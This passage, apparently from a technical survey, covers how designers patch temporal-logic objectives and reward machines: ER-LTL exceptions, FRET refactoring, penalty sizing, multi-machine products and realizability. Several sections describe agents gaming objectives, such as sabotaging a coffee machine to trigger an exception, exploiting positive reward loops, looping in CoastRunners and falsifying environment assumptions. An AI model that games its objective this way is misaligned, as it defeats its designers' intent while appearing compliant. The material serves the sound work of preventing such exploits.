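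After the first three rules, the translation expands the part about coffee into "(if not *broken* then *coffee*) and (if *broken* then *tea*)". It then reaches the original request. The second rule is an exception to that request with the condition "true", so the original now applies only if true is false, which is never. What remains is

eventually ((if not *broken* then *coffee*) and (if *broken* then *tea*) and eventually *back*).

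The fourth rule is an exception to the exception. It limits tea to the case "*broken* and not *new machine*" and restores coffee in all other cases. The fifth rule applies exactly when tea was still acceptable, so it replaces plain tea with tea and sugar from a machine that was set to hot one step earlier.

John needs the second rule only because his first request gave no label to the word "coffee". The rule neither adds nor removes a demand, but to supply the label he has to write out the entire request again. Zhao says that a designer must declare a sub-formula modifiable before adding exceptions to it. This is easy for a goal of two propositions, but for a long objective John would need to know the exact text, which McCarthy wanted to avoid.

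The same device can replace any goal with any other. A rule attached to r₀ with the condition "true" cancels the original request, and John can choose any consequent. Zhao notes that a designer can eliminate every existing requirement this way and start again. ER-LTL would still get a perfect score if we counted edited rules. Because McCarthy's criterion is convenience, a fairer measure is how much a designer must know and write to make a change. By that measure, "if *broken*, then *tea*" succeeds, but the rule that restates the request is surgery, even though it is formally an addition.

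John may also change his mind while the agent is on its way. Zhao handles this with progression, which rewrites a goal after each step into a goal for the rest of the run. For instance, "next p" becomes p. The method progresses the labelled rules instead of their LTL translation, so later exceptions still have labels to attach to. Zhao states that progressing and then translating gives the same result as translating and then progressing.

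Ideally, a rule's form would show whether it is a constraint or an exception. Baral and Zhao correctly state that a rule attached to g makes any program at least as strict, since such a rule only adds a conjunct. Their claim that a rule whose consequent is "true" makes any program at least as lenient is too broad, because the language allows labels inside conditions. For example, adding "if *broken*, then true" under r₂ to the goal "if (*coffee*, with exceptions under r₂), then eventually *back*" makes the goal's condition hold whenever the machine is broken. An agent without coffee then has to come back in cases where it was previously free to stay away. Zhao's later thesis states and proves only the claim about g.

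### Exceptions that the agent can trigger

Baral and Zhao wrote for a user whose information arrives piecemeal, and they assumed an agent that plans for whatever the current formula requires. They did not consider an agent that looks for the easiest way to satisfy the formula. Such an agent can exploit an exception if it can bring about the exception's condition.

Their proof that ER-LTL is nonmonotonic contains a stark case. The program starts with "always p". The added exception has the condition "eventually q" and the same formula as its consequent. The translation gives "(if not eventually q, then always p) and (if eventually q, then eventually q)". The second half is trivially true, and the first half means

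(eventually q) or (always p).

Baral and Zhao used the rule only as a small example in a proof and did not recommend it as a patch, but a designer could easily write something like it. Let p be "the vase is whole" and q be "the owner asks the robot to break it". The robot can then break the vase on Monday and still meet the objective if the owner asks on Friday. If the robot can provoke the request, p no longer constrains it. The exception also makes violations harder to detect. A single breakage used to prove that the robot had failed, but now no finite stretch of behaviour proves it while q could still happen.

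A better exception limits how much it excuses. If its condition is "eventually *asked*" and its consequent is "(not *broken*) until *asked*", the translation is equivalent to the correct edit given earlier, so the vase is safe until the request arrives. For a demand that should lapse only temporarily, the designer can put the label inside the "always", giving "always (p or q)", which excuses the agent only at steps where q holds. In both versions, an agent that controls the condition can still excuse itself.

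In John's errand, the agent can use this control to avoid bringing coffee. Suppose that the coffee machine takes five minutes to fill a cup, the tea machine takes one, and the agent prefers to finish early. It walks up to the coffee machine, breaks it in a few seconds, takes a cup of tea and returns. When it holds the tea, *broken* is true, so "if not *broken* then *coffee*" holds trivially and the tea satisfies "if *broken* then *tea*".

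Under the original request, sabotaging the machine would have been self-defeating, because a broken machine makes no coffee. The exception made sabotage an easier way to satisfy the request. An added conjunct can only expose loopholes that already existed, but an exception can create new ones by admitting traces that the formula previously ruled out. The designer therefore has to examine those traces after adding each exception.

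John could prevent the sabotage by testing the condition before the agent acts. In LTL, a proposition outside any temporal operator refers to step 0. If John attaches the rule "if *broken*, then eventually (*tea* and eventually *back*)" directly to r₀, the condition in the translation holds only if the machine was broken at the start, which the agent cannot influence. This version is also shorter, since it does not restate the request. However, if the machine breaks down by itself while the agent is on the way, the objective still requires the agent to bring John a coffee.

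Alternatively, John could keep the later test and forbid sabotage with a constraint, "always not *sabotaged*". A labelling function that takes the agent's action as an input can make *sabotaged* true whenever that action turns a working machine into a broken one. This function would miss an agent that leaves a tap dripping onto the machine, which is another instance of the ramification problem.

### Exceptions that apply together

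ER-LTL does not rank exceptions under the same label. If the conditions of two of them hold at once, both consequents apply. Suppose that John's request is "eventually *coffee*", and that he adds two exceptions to it:

- if *broken*, then eventually *tea*;
- if *evening*, then always (not *coffee* and not *tea*).

Each is sensible, but on an evening when the machine is broken, the translated formula requires tea at some step and forbids it at every step. Both conditions refer to step 0, so the agent can't make either one false, and no trace that begins this way satisfies the objective. A person would understand that John wants no drink in that case.

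A planner given this formula would report that there is no plan. A learning agent rewarded only for satisfying the formula could do worse. A single clash between drinks would make every run that evening earn the same reward, so the agent would have no reason to respect any other clause, including the one about the vase.

John can resolve the clash by adding the rule "if *evening*, then always (not *coffee* and not *tea*)" under the label of the tea exception. The addition is small, but he has to notice the overlap and know which label to use. Ten exceptions under one label make 45 pairs to check, and three exceptions can conflict even if no two of them do.

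Instead of repairing the formulas automatically, a designer can choose a logic that tolerates the conflict. In 2012, Son and colleagues presented a way to express temporal goals in default logic, where a rule applies unless something contradicts it. If no plan can satisfy two goals together, their language accepts any plan that satisfies one of them. With more goals, each acceptable plan satisfies a set of goals to which no other could be added without conflict. Their example is a traveller going from New York to San Francisco who wants both the fastest and the cheapest journey.

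This works well for an impartial traveller. But an agent that games its objective could choose which of the conflicting demands to drop, and on John's evening it could bring tea. Son and colleagues also let the user rank goals, which removes that choice but requires the user to anticipate the conflict.

### Repeated text in an engine controller

A simpler obstacle for engineers who write temporal requirements for real machines is that the text they need to change appears in many places. Many of them use NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which translates requirements written in a restricted English called FRETISH into temporal logic.

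In *FRETting about Requirements*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021) applied FRET to the software controller of a civilian aircraft engine. Their industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases, and the two sides met monthly for ten months to clarify them. They produced 14 general "parent" requirements and 28 detailed "child" requirements. One parent requires the controller to meet its control objectives under sensor faults while it tracks the pilot's commands. Its children define terms such as "sensor fault", which means a reading that is missing or differs from its nominal value by more than a margin R.

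In FRET, a child requirement does not inherit definitions from its parent, so the definition of a sensor fault had to appear in full in every child that used it. Farrell and colleagues reported that they often had to make the same change by hand in several places, which took a great deal of time. They proposed refactoring the requirements, a practice from programming that reorganises a text without changing its meaning.

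Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022), in *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, found that nine recurring definitions appeared 132 times in total in the same requirements, with the one for sensor faults appearing eight times. They moved each definition into its own requirement, which the others refer to by name. This left nine definitions and reduced the number of requirements from 42 to 39. To change the margin R in the definition of a sensor fault, an engineer would now edit one line.

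They then compared the old and new formulas with Spot, a program that can decide whether two temporal formulas are equivalent. Of the 30 requirements, 24 had kept their meaning. The other six had become stricter, because each had contained one part of the control objectives and now contained all three. The original requirements together already covered all three parts, so the set as a whole still meant the same thing.

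Luckcuck and colleagues did this work by hand, because FRET treated a reference to another requirement as an ordinary true-or-false variable. Luckcuck, Sheridan and Farrell have since published a catalogue of refactorings, along with Mu-FRET, an extension of FRET that applies them and formally verifies that the meaning has not changed.

Teams still edit requirements by hand, however. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress. Five of them contained the same two-stage procedure for recovering from failures, which the team had to edit repeatedly as its meaning became clearer. They say Mu-FRET could have helped, but they have not yet tried it on this project.

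Refactoring confines the next patch to a smaller part of the formula, but the designer still has to write that patch. Because a patch is meant to change the formula's meaning, an equivalence check cannot show that it is correct. The designer could still use a comparison like the one with Spot to classify the patch. If the new formula entails the old one, the patch only added constraints. If the old formula entails the new one, it only added exceptions. If neither entails the other, the patch did both, and the designer should look for behaviour that the old formula ruled out and the new one allows.

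The dressing robot is also a real example of overlapping conditions. One requirement was to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. Two others required the robot to use several modes of communication before confirming, one if a spoken command was incomplete and the other if background noise was overpowering. These requirements conflict when the robot receives an ambiguous command in a noisy room. FRET's consistency checker found the conflict, and Chakraborty and colleagues rewrote the requirement on ambiguity. They repeated the check but do not report whether the rewrite removed every conflict, and they warn that such a change can cause new conflicts elsewhere.

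### New numbers, objects and propositions

By McCarthy's ranking, LTL tolerates additive elaborations as long as they are constraints. ER-LTL also tolerates exceptions if the relevant part of the goal has a label. Neither helps much with the other kinds of change he listed.

| Change | Office example | In LTL | In ER-LTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint | Never break the vase | Add a conjunct | Add a rule to g |
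| Exception | The robot may break the vase once the owner asks | Edit the formula | Add a rule under a label |
| Stricter number | Deliver within 20 seconds, not 30 | Add a conjunct | Add a rule to g |
| Looser number | Deliver within 40 seconds, not 30 | Edit the formula | Restate the requirement in a new rule |
| New object | There is a second vase | Add a conjunct for it | Add a rule for it |
| New argument | There is a second robot | Rewrite the affected clauses | Restate the goal in a new rule |

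A designer can tighten a time limit from 30 seconds to 20 by adding a constraint. The old clause can stay, because a delivery within 20 seconds is also within 30. To allow 40 seconds, the designer has to find and disable the old limit, which may occur more than once in the formula. Chakraborty and colleagues required corrective action within 30 seconds. The 30 appears once in their FRETISH sentence but twice in the LTL formula that FRET generated from it, so editing the sentence is safer than editing the formula.

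Defining a number in one place can also be a mistake. The team's source requirements used "timely" in several places, and after consulting an expert on the dressing task, the team set it at 5 ticks of the system's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. A shared definition would have been easier to patch, but it would have been wrong for at least one of those requirements.

Propositional LTL has no quantifiers such as "for every vase", so a designer needs one proposition and one clause for each vase, including any added later. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) confirms that FRET does not support first-order temporal logic, which would provide quantifiers. Farrell and colleagues needed one rule to cover four engine sensors, so they wrote a parameter S and relied on the reader to interpret it as "every sensor", which they admitted was a slight abuse of notation. A designer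 can avoid the problem by defining *broken* as "some vase is broken". The formula then covers a second vase unchanged, but someone has to update the labelling function.

Adding a second robot causes a bigger problem for the objective. Suppose that *coffee* now means "some robot is at the coffee machine" and *office* means "some robot is at the office". One robot can visit the machine while the other goes to the office without coffee, and together they satisfy "eventually (*coffee* and eventually *office*)". The designer has to split each proposition by robot and rewrite the clause to say that the same robot does both. McCarthy discusses this kind of change, where a predicate needs another argument, and in ER-LTL the only way to make it is with a rule that replaces the goal.

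Patches most often need new propositions. John's five rules introduce *broken*, *new machine*, *tea*, *hot* and *sugar*, and each proposition needs a sensor or rule to set its value, as in the vase clause. If the labelling function labels the coffee machine as broken when its display is only in sleep mode, the agent can bring tea even though the machine works, without sabotaging anything.

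## Changing a reward machine after an exploit

In LTL, a designer can add a constraint with one more conjunct, however long the formula already is. To add a constraint to a reward machine, the designer has to encode it in the machine's states and transitions, and usually has to decide how much reward the agent should lose by violating it.

### Why states multiply

Suppose a robot patrols four corner rooms in the order A, B, C, D and earns a reward of 1 for each completed round. Its reward machine has four states, one for each room that can come next. The proposition *A* is true only at the step when the robot enters room A, and *B*, *C* and *D* work the same way. During a fire alarm, the robot keeps entering rooms and gets in people's way, so the designer adds the patch "after an alarm, enter no room until the alarm is cleared".

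This patch requires memory, because whether the robot may enter room B depends on what happened earlier. A monitor, which is a small machine for a single rule, can supply the memory with three states:

- In *quiet*, no alarm is pending. When *alarm* becomes true, the monitor moves to *waiting*.
- In *waiting*, the monitor returns to *quiet* when *cleared* becomes true. If the robot enters a room before that, the monitor moves to *violated*.
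- In *violated*, the task is over and the robot earns nothing more.

The designer combines the two machines by building their product. Each state of the product is a pair, such as "B comes next" with *waiting*, and each new label updates both halves of the pair. The patrol has four states and the monitor has two besides its violation state, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. All stages of the patrol can share one violation state because the robot earns nothing after a violation, so the patched machine has nine states instead of four. A ban that needs no memory, such as "Never break the vase", would add only a violation state, although each of the four old states would need a new transition to it.

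Suppose the designer adds two more patches of the same kind, for wet floors and private meetings, each with its own all-clear signal. Any combination of the three warnings can be pending, so the product has 4 × 2³ + 1 = 33 states. No smaller machine would do the same job, because each combination requires a different set of signals before the robot may enter a room. Adding oars to the river puzzle caused a similar problem for Amarel's encoding.

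The designer can keep the patrol and the monitors as separate machines and run them in parallel instead of writing out their product. For three patches, this takes 4 + 9 = 13 states.

| Patches | States in a single machine | States in separate machines | Live combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 33 | 13 | 32 |
| 10 | 4,097 | 34 | 4,096 |

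Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, built a framework that runs machines in parallel like this. The text of each patch stays local. The alarm monitor does not mention the patrol, so the designer can delete the monitor later without changing anything else. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also point out that translating temporal logic into a reward machine typically produces a large automaton that obscures the original task. Writing the patch in LTL and translating it with software would therefore hide the automaton's growth without preventing it.

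The learning problem grows in either case, because the agent must account for the current state of every machine. OfficeWorld has 108 cells and four possible moves. An agent that stores an estimate of future reward for each combination of cell, move and machine state needs 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728 estimates for the original patrol. With three patches, it needs 108 × 4 × 32 = 13,824.

Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this problem. After each move, their algorithm works out what would have happened if the reward machine had been in each of its other states, and the agent learns from all of these cases. A robot that has never encountered an alarm in room B can still learn that entering the room during one would end the task. The extra updates make training slower. On a single task in the office world, training took 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds for ordinary learning.

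### Combining the rewards

"And" has one meaning in LTL, but the rewards of parallel machines can be combined in several ways. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a combination for teams, and *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) uses much the same definition. The combined machine gives a reward of 1 when every component has reached a final state, which suits a job that several agents have to finish together. An alarm rule is never finished, though, so a designer would have to declare its live states final. The definition also keeps every combination of component states, including those with a violation, which gives 12 states for one patch and 108 for three.

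Other rules for combining rewards suit patches better, but they differ in how a violation affects the total. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), the agent receives the sum of all the monitors' rewards unless it violates a safety rule, when it receives a single fixed reward instead. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tracks a separate copy of the automaton for each part of a conjunction and averages the copies' rewards. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use a weighted sum.

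When the rewards from several machines are summed or averaged, an agent can offset a loss on one machine with a gain on another. A patch that only adds one more term to the total therefore penalizes the exploit without forbidding it. The fixed number for safety violations comes closer to a prohibition, but whether it deters the agent depends on the size of the other rewards.

### New propositions and transition guards

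The alarm patch also needs two new propositions. The patrol uses four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labels. Adding *alarm* makes 32, and adding *cleared* makes 64. If the designer had written the patrol as an explicit table, with one row for each machine state and label, adding *cleared* would double the table from 128 rows to 256. The designer would have to fill in the 128 new rows even though the patrol had not changed.

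Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by putting a formula, called a guard, on each transition. A transition with the guard *B* applies to every label that contains *B*, so it needs no change when the designer adds *cleared* to the vocabulary.

Guards have their own drawback, because two guards on transitions out of the same state must never be true together. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a crafting game in which an agent makes a book from paper and leather, which it can obtain in either order. The first state has one transition for starting on the paper and another for starting on the leather. If the agent came across both materials in one step, both transitions would apply, so one guard has to exclude the other material explicitly.

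The same problem arises if the designer adds a transition for *alarm* directly to the patrol machine. An alarm can sound just as the robot enters room B, so the old guard *B* has to become "*B* and not *alarm*". The designer therefore has to edit existing transitions to add a new one. A separate monitor avoids these edits, because its guards only have to exclude one another.

### How large a penalty must be

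The monitor's violation state gives no reward, which is enough to deter a robot from a violation that is certain to end its patrol but may not deter it from taking a risk. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a patrol in which an electrical wire dangles across the path between rooms A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B through D and C and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which disables the robot with probability 1/5 but opens the shorter route if the repair succeeds.

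Hahn and colleagues do not work through the sums, but some illustrative numbers show the problem. Suppose that a safe round takes 12 steps, a round after the repair takes 8, and the repair itself takes no time. A learning agent usually discounts future reward, which means that it multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. If the robot earns 1 at the end of every n-step round, its patrol is worth

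γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + γ³ⁿ + … = γⁿ / (1 − γⁿ).

With γ = 0.95, the safe patrol is worth 1.18. The short patrol is worth 1.97, and the robot survives to carry it out with probability 0.8. Attempting the repair is therefore worth 1.58, so the robot attempts it. Adding a violation state for "the robot is disabled" would not change this, because a disabled robot already receives no reward.

The designer could instead impose a penalty P at the moment of breakage. This reduces the value of the attempt by 0.2 × P, so P has to exceed (1.58 − 1.18) / 0.2, or about 2.0. The threshold rises steeply with the discount factor:

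| Discount factor | Safe patrol | Attempted repair | Penalty must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 7.80 | 9.56 | 8.8 |
| 0.999 | 82.8 | 99.6 | 84 |

A penalty of 3 would work as a patch at a discount factor of 0.95 but not at 0.99. This factor is often a setting of the learning algorithm, and whoever changes it may not know that a patch depends on it.

Several other changes would also make the penalty too small, even if the rule about breakage stayed the same. If the designer doubles the reward for a round, the threshold at γ = 0.95 doubles to 4.0. If the risk of breakage is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 5, the threshold rises to 13.9. If a sensor takes 20 steps to register the breakage, discounting shrinks the penalty, so it has to exceed 5.6. The patch is a single number on one transition, but the right number depends on the rest of the machine, the environment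 and the learning algorithm.

The designer can set the penalty too high. Suppose that every safe round also begins with a 1 percent chance of breakage. At γ = 0.95, any penalty above about 53 gives patrolling a negative value, and the robot does best by never leaving its corner.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and others, which says that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are optimal. This holds for any function Φ, however large its values, so the designer can safely use the extra reward to guide an agent towards a goal. For the same reason, the extra reward cannot patch an exploit that is the optimal policy, as the exploit is here.

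### Ranking a requirement above the reward

Hahn and colleagues remove the penalty from the objective. Their omega-regular reward machine is an ordinary reward machine in which the designer also marks some transitions as accepting. A run meets the logical requirement if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Omega-regular requirements are the requirements on infinite traces that such machines can express, and they include everything in LTL.

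The agent first maximises the probability of meeting the requirement and uses the discounted reward only to break ties. For the patrol with the wire, the designer marks the completion of a round as accepting. The safe strategy completes rounds forever with probability 1, and the risky one does so with probability 0.8. The agent therefore chooses the safe strategy whatever the discount factor, the length of a round or the reward. This patch is very local, because it marks one stage of the patrol and contains no number.

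Training a learning agent requires choosing a number again, since standard learning algorithms maximise a single quantity. Hahn and colleagues translate the two-part objective into an ordinary reward problem that gives a bonus f for meeting the requirement. They prove that every sufficiently large f ranks strategies correctly, provided that another parameter of the translation is close enough to 1. Apart from some constants, the f in their proof is the largest possible difference in reward between two strategies, divided by the smallest amount by which an inferior strategy reduces the probability of meeting the requirement. The threshold of 2.0 for the penalty came from a similar division.

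So somebody still has to choose a number, f, but it is now a setting of the learning algorithm and not part of the objective. In theory, setting it too high does no harm, because the designer wanted a strict ranking. In the experiments, f was 10 for the patrol with the wire, 100 for two other office tasks and 500 for a further example. The patrol took 350,000 training episodes, and the robot learned to avoid the wire. Hahn and colleagues checked all the learned strategies against exact calculations, which require a full model of the environment.

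The strict ranking also has drawbacks. The robot would take an hour's detour on every round even if that lowered the risk of damage by only one in a million. A requirement to do something infinitely often also sets no deadline. Hahn and colleagues describe an agent that chooses a or b at every step, earns 1 for a and nothing for b, and must choose b infinitely often. No strategy is best, because the agent can always earn more by putting off b for longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can choose a for the first 459 steps, collect 99 percent of the maximum reward and only then start on b.

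This kind of delay undermines their suggested fix for CoastRunners, the racing game in which the boat circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly. The fix keeps the reward for targets and also requires the boat to finish the race eventually. The boat could meet that requirement and still collect nearly the maximum score by circling the lagoon for a very long time before finishing. The designer would have to patch the objective again with a time limit.

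### What the extensions make easier to change

Ranking helps only with requirements that the designer has thought of. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines in general have this limit. If a designer forgets to penalise an unwanted change to the environment, a policy can be optimal under the machine and still have harmful side effects. The agent may also find other unintended ways of earning reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that reward machines do not solve this problem in general, though they may make it easier to specify tasks that extend over time. Hahn and colleagues also think designers cannot eliminate gaming in advance, but suggest that each instance can give the designer a clue to a missing constraint.

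Since 2023, researchers have extended reward machines in several ways. Each extension makes certain elaborations shorter to write, but none identifies the missing constraint.

**New objects.** Like LTL, an ordinary reward machine needs a separate proposition for each object. If the task is to visit all the yellow checkpoints in any order, the machine also has to record which ones the agent has visited. This takes three states with two checkpoints and 63 with six. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) puts first-order logic on the transitions, so a guard can express "all yellow checkpoints" or "any blue checkpoint". One state is then enough for any number of yellow checkpoints, and the designer can add more checkpoints without changing the machine.

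The agent still needs information about which checkpoints remain, so the software adds one indicator per checkpoint to the agent's observations. Ardon and colleagues trained agents with two yellow checkpoints and then moved them to environments with four and six. They kept the machine and the policy for reaching the final goal, and retrained only the policy for visiting yellow checkpoints. The agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch.

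In this language, a guard such as "all doors locked" becomes true once the agent has observed each door locked at some time during the current stage, even if the doors were never all locked at once. A robot with a single padlock could satisfy it by moving the padlock from door to door. The definition works well for visits, which nobody can undo, but using it for a condition that has to last creates an exploit.

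**New thresholds.** Suppose an agent sees the letter A some number of times, then B, and must then go to C if it saw fewer than three As and to D otherwise. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each count below the threshold, so raising the threshold from 3 to 30 adds 27 states. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, write the reward in a language that can store and compare numbers. The designer can then raise the threshold by changing one number in one line, which McCarthy would call changing a parameter.

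In another task, the environment showed the agent a number N, and the agent had to visit D exactly N times after visiting B and C. Donnelly and colleagues compared their method with counting reward automata, machines with built-in counters. The researchers had defined the automata's inputs only for numbers up to 3, and the agents trained with them failed on larger numbers. The agents trained with the new language succeeded on every number tested, up to 10. However, a monitor that stores numbers may have infinitely many states, so the usual guarantee that table-based learning converges no longer holds in general, though the tasks in the experiments had finitely many states.

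**Time windows and measurements.** Signal temporal logic is related to LTL but describes measured quantities over explicit time intervals. It can express "the cart stays left of centre for 300 steps", which would take hundreds of states in an ordinary reward machine. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use such formulas as the events that move a reward machine from state to state.

In one of their experiments, they fixed an observed failure with an additive patch. A cart balances a pole and has to move to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. It earns a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step once it has reached A, and 10 per step while it is in B. In some training runs, the cart reached A and stayed on the left, collecting 2 per step. A better policy was available, but the agent had stopped searching for one. The patch was a second machine that ends the episode if,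 starting from some step between 100 and 200, the cart stays left of centre for 300 steps. Some of the ten runs without the patch ended with a total reward of around 800, while all ten runs with it reached about 3,000, which indicates a completed task.

The patch left the original machine unchanged, but its effect still depends on the rewards elsewhere. Ending an episode hurts an agent that earns at least 1 per step, but it would benefit an agent that receives a negative reward at each step. The patch also leaves a loophole. Every 300-step window that it checks includes steps 200 to 400, so a cart that crosses the centre once during that time and then returns to A never triggers it. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues do not report a run that did this, and B gives far more reward. In a driving experiment, they still had to balance speed, safety and lane choice by adjusting rewards and penalties by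 hand.

**Shared procedures.** Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe hierarchies of reward machines in which one machine can call another as a subroutine. The machine for a book calls the machines for paper and leather, and the machine for a map also calls the one for paper. If the recipe for paper changes, the designer edits only the paper machine, as with the refactored engine requirements. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the number of states in an equivalent machine without calls can grow exponentially with the number of levels of calls.

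Hierarchies do not help much with prohibitions, however. A violation in any called machine fails the whole task, but only the machine currently running can register one. The rule about alarms applies at every stage, so the designer would have to add it to every machine that might be running when an alarm sounds. A monitor running in parallel is better suited to such a rule.

### Machines that language models write and criticise

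A designer can also have a language model write the reward machine and do much of the checking. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o an English description of a task and a picture of the environment. The model produced a reward machine, Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each state. A model prompted to act as a critic then reviewed this work, and the first model revised it in response. A person could replace the critic in any round.

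The critic's instructions include a search for possible exploits:

- Every relevant change in the environment should have a transition or fall under a default, and the critic should name any missing edge cases.
- Progress should earn reward, setbacks should not, and the critic should suggest penalties for failures that the machine punishes too lightly.
- The amounts of reward should not allow reward hacking.
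- The order of the states should enforce the task, without unreachable states or unintended loops.

The critic also checks that the machine is compact and correctly formatted, then approves it or lists the changes needed. This happens before training, so the critic has to predict exploits from the text of the machine.

For a task with a key and a locked door, a person who checked the reward machine after three rounds found it correct. In a related task, the machine did not allow for the agent dropping the key after picking it up. A person had to point this out, although the instructions call for edge cases of this kind. In robotic tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the rewards led the agent to grasp an object without taking it where it should go. A person rescaled the rewards but did not change the transitions.

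The repair for the dropped key shows how closely transitions and rewards depend on each other. The agent receives a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key. If the new transition had only returned the machine to its first state, the agent could have collected this reward indefinitely by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. The final machine prevents this by giving a reward of −0.1 for dropping the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking up the key and dropping it one step later still yields a net reward of 0.001, but this is too little to matter.

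Creus Castanver and colleagues state a general condition for avoiding such loops. The best policy for the original task stays the best if no loop through the machine has a positive total reward, and if the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. They write that all the machines in their experiments satisfy the condition on loops, but the Meta-World machine in their appendix does not:

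| Event | Machine state before and after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The arm comes near the object | u₀ → u₁ | +0.2 |
| The arm grasps the object | u₁ → u₂ | +0.4 |
| The arm lets go | u₂ → u₀ | −0.4 |

The penalty for letting go cancels the reward for grasping, but the machine also returns to a state in which the agent can earn the reward for approaching again, so each loop earns 0.2. Before discounting, 15 loops are worth 3.0, which is more than the 2.9 for completing the task through every stage of the machine. Raising the penalty to 0.6 would fix this. Creus Castanver and colleagues do not report that any agent exploited the loop, but the critic had instructions to find this sort of fault.

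A short program can find this fault without a language model, because searching a graph for a loop with a positive total is a standard problem with an exact solution. Creus Castanver and colleagues mention formal verification as a future way to correct such machines automatically, and checking the condition on loops would be an easy place to start.

The Python code for the labelling function is harder to check. In one task, the function for "entered the goal room" returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. This is correct only if the goal room fills those columns. If someone later moves the room, the agent can earn the reward for entering it by walking left, and a program that checks the reward machine would not detect the error.

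## Patches that contradict each other or make the task impossible

Adding a constraint can only remove traces from the set the specification allows, so enough constraints can leave none, or only traces that the agent cannot produce.

Suppose an office robot has to come when its owner calls. To save battery, it enters the office silently, and people trip over it. The designer makes it beep whenever it is in the office. It then beeps through a meeting, so the designer adds another patch.

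| Rule | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Come when called | always (if *call*, then next *office*) |
| Beep in the office | always (if *office*, then *beep*) |
| Keep quiet in meetings | always (if *meeting*, then next not *beep*) |

The robot controls *office* and *beep*, and can reach the office in one step. People control *call* and *meeting*.

An objective is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. These rules are satisfiable, because they all hold if nobody ever calls and the robot stays silently in the corridor. An objective is realizable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. These rules are not realizable, because if someone calls during a meeting, the robot must be in the office at the next step and so must beep, but it must also not beep. Any two of the rules are realizable together, so a designer who checks patches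 in pairs would miss the problem, as with overlapping exceptions in ER-LTL.

A realizability check treats the objective as a game in which the environment moves and the agent responds. If the agent cannot win, the environment has a counter-strategy, a way of choosing moves that forces a violation whatever the agent does. Here the environment can force a violation by producing a call during a meeting.

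The designer could make the rules realizable again by adding the assumption that nobody calls during meetings. The robot then has to obey the rules only if that assumption holds.

### Making the assumption false

An objective of the form "if assumption, then guarantee" is true whenever the assumption is false. An agent can therefore meet it by making the assumption false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. The robot that broke the coffee machine to avoid fetching coffee did much the same.

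Programs that derive strategies from formulas can also satisfy a specification by making its assumption fail. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells. One robot must keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other keeps visiting the remaining two. An existing tool produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the other to move away, then stays forever in one of the other robot's target corners. The other robot can no longer fulfil the assumption, so the strategy counts as correct even though the first robot never completes its own rounds.

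Majumdar and colleagues instead require strategies that always leave the environment some way to fulfil its recurring assumptions. Their algorithm finds such strategies with the same asymptotic running time as the usual method. A designer can't get this protection by adding a clause to the objective, because a single trace doesn't show whether the other robot could still have reached its corner under a different continuation.

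*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) suggests that the system should not be able to falsify an assumption. The assumption about calls meets this condition because people control both *call* and *meeting*.

### GR(1) specifications

Much of the work on repairing specifications uses GR(1) ("generalised reactivity of rank 1"), a restricted part of LTL. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Both can include conditions on the first step, invariants that hold at every step, and goals that must come true again and again. Building a strategy takes polynomial time, whereas for full LTL it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

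The usual definition of realizability for GR(1) prevents some vacuous strategies by requiring the system to keep its invariants for as long as the environment has kept its own. Bloem and colleagues show the limits of this requirement with a system that grants requests. The specification assumes that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the system must grant each request at the next step, it loses as soon as it refuses one. But if it only has to grant each request eventually, it can refuse forever without breaking its guarantee at any particular step. The environment must then either repeat its request or stop making requests, and either one breaks an assumption.

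### Repairing a shield during use

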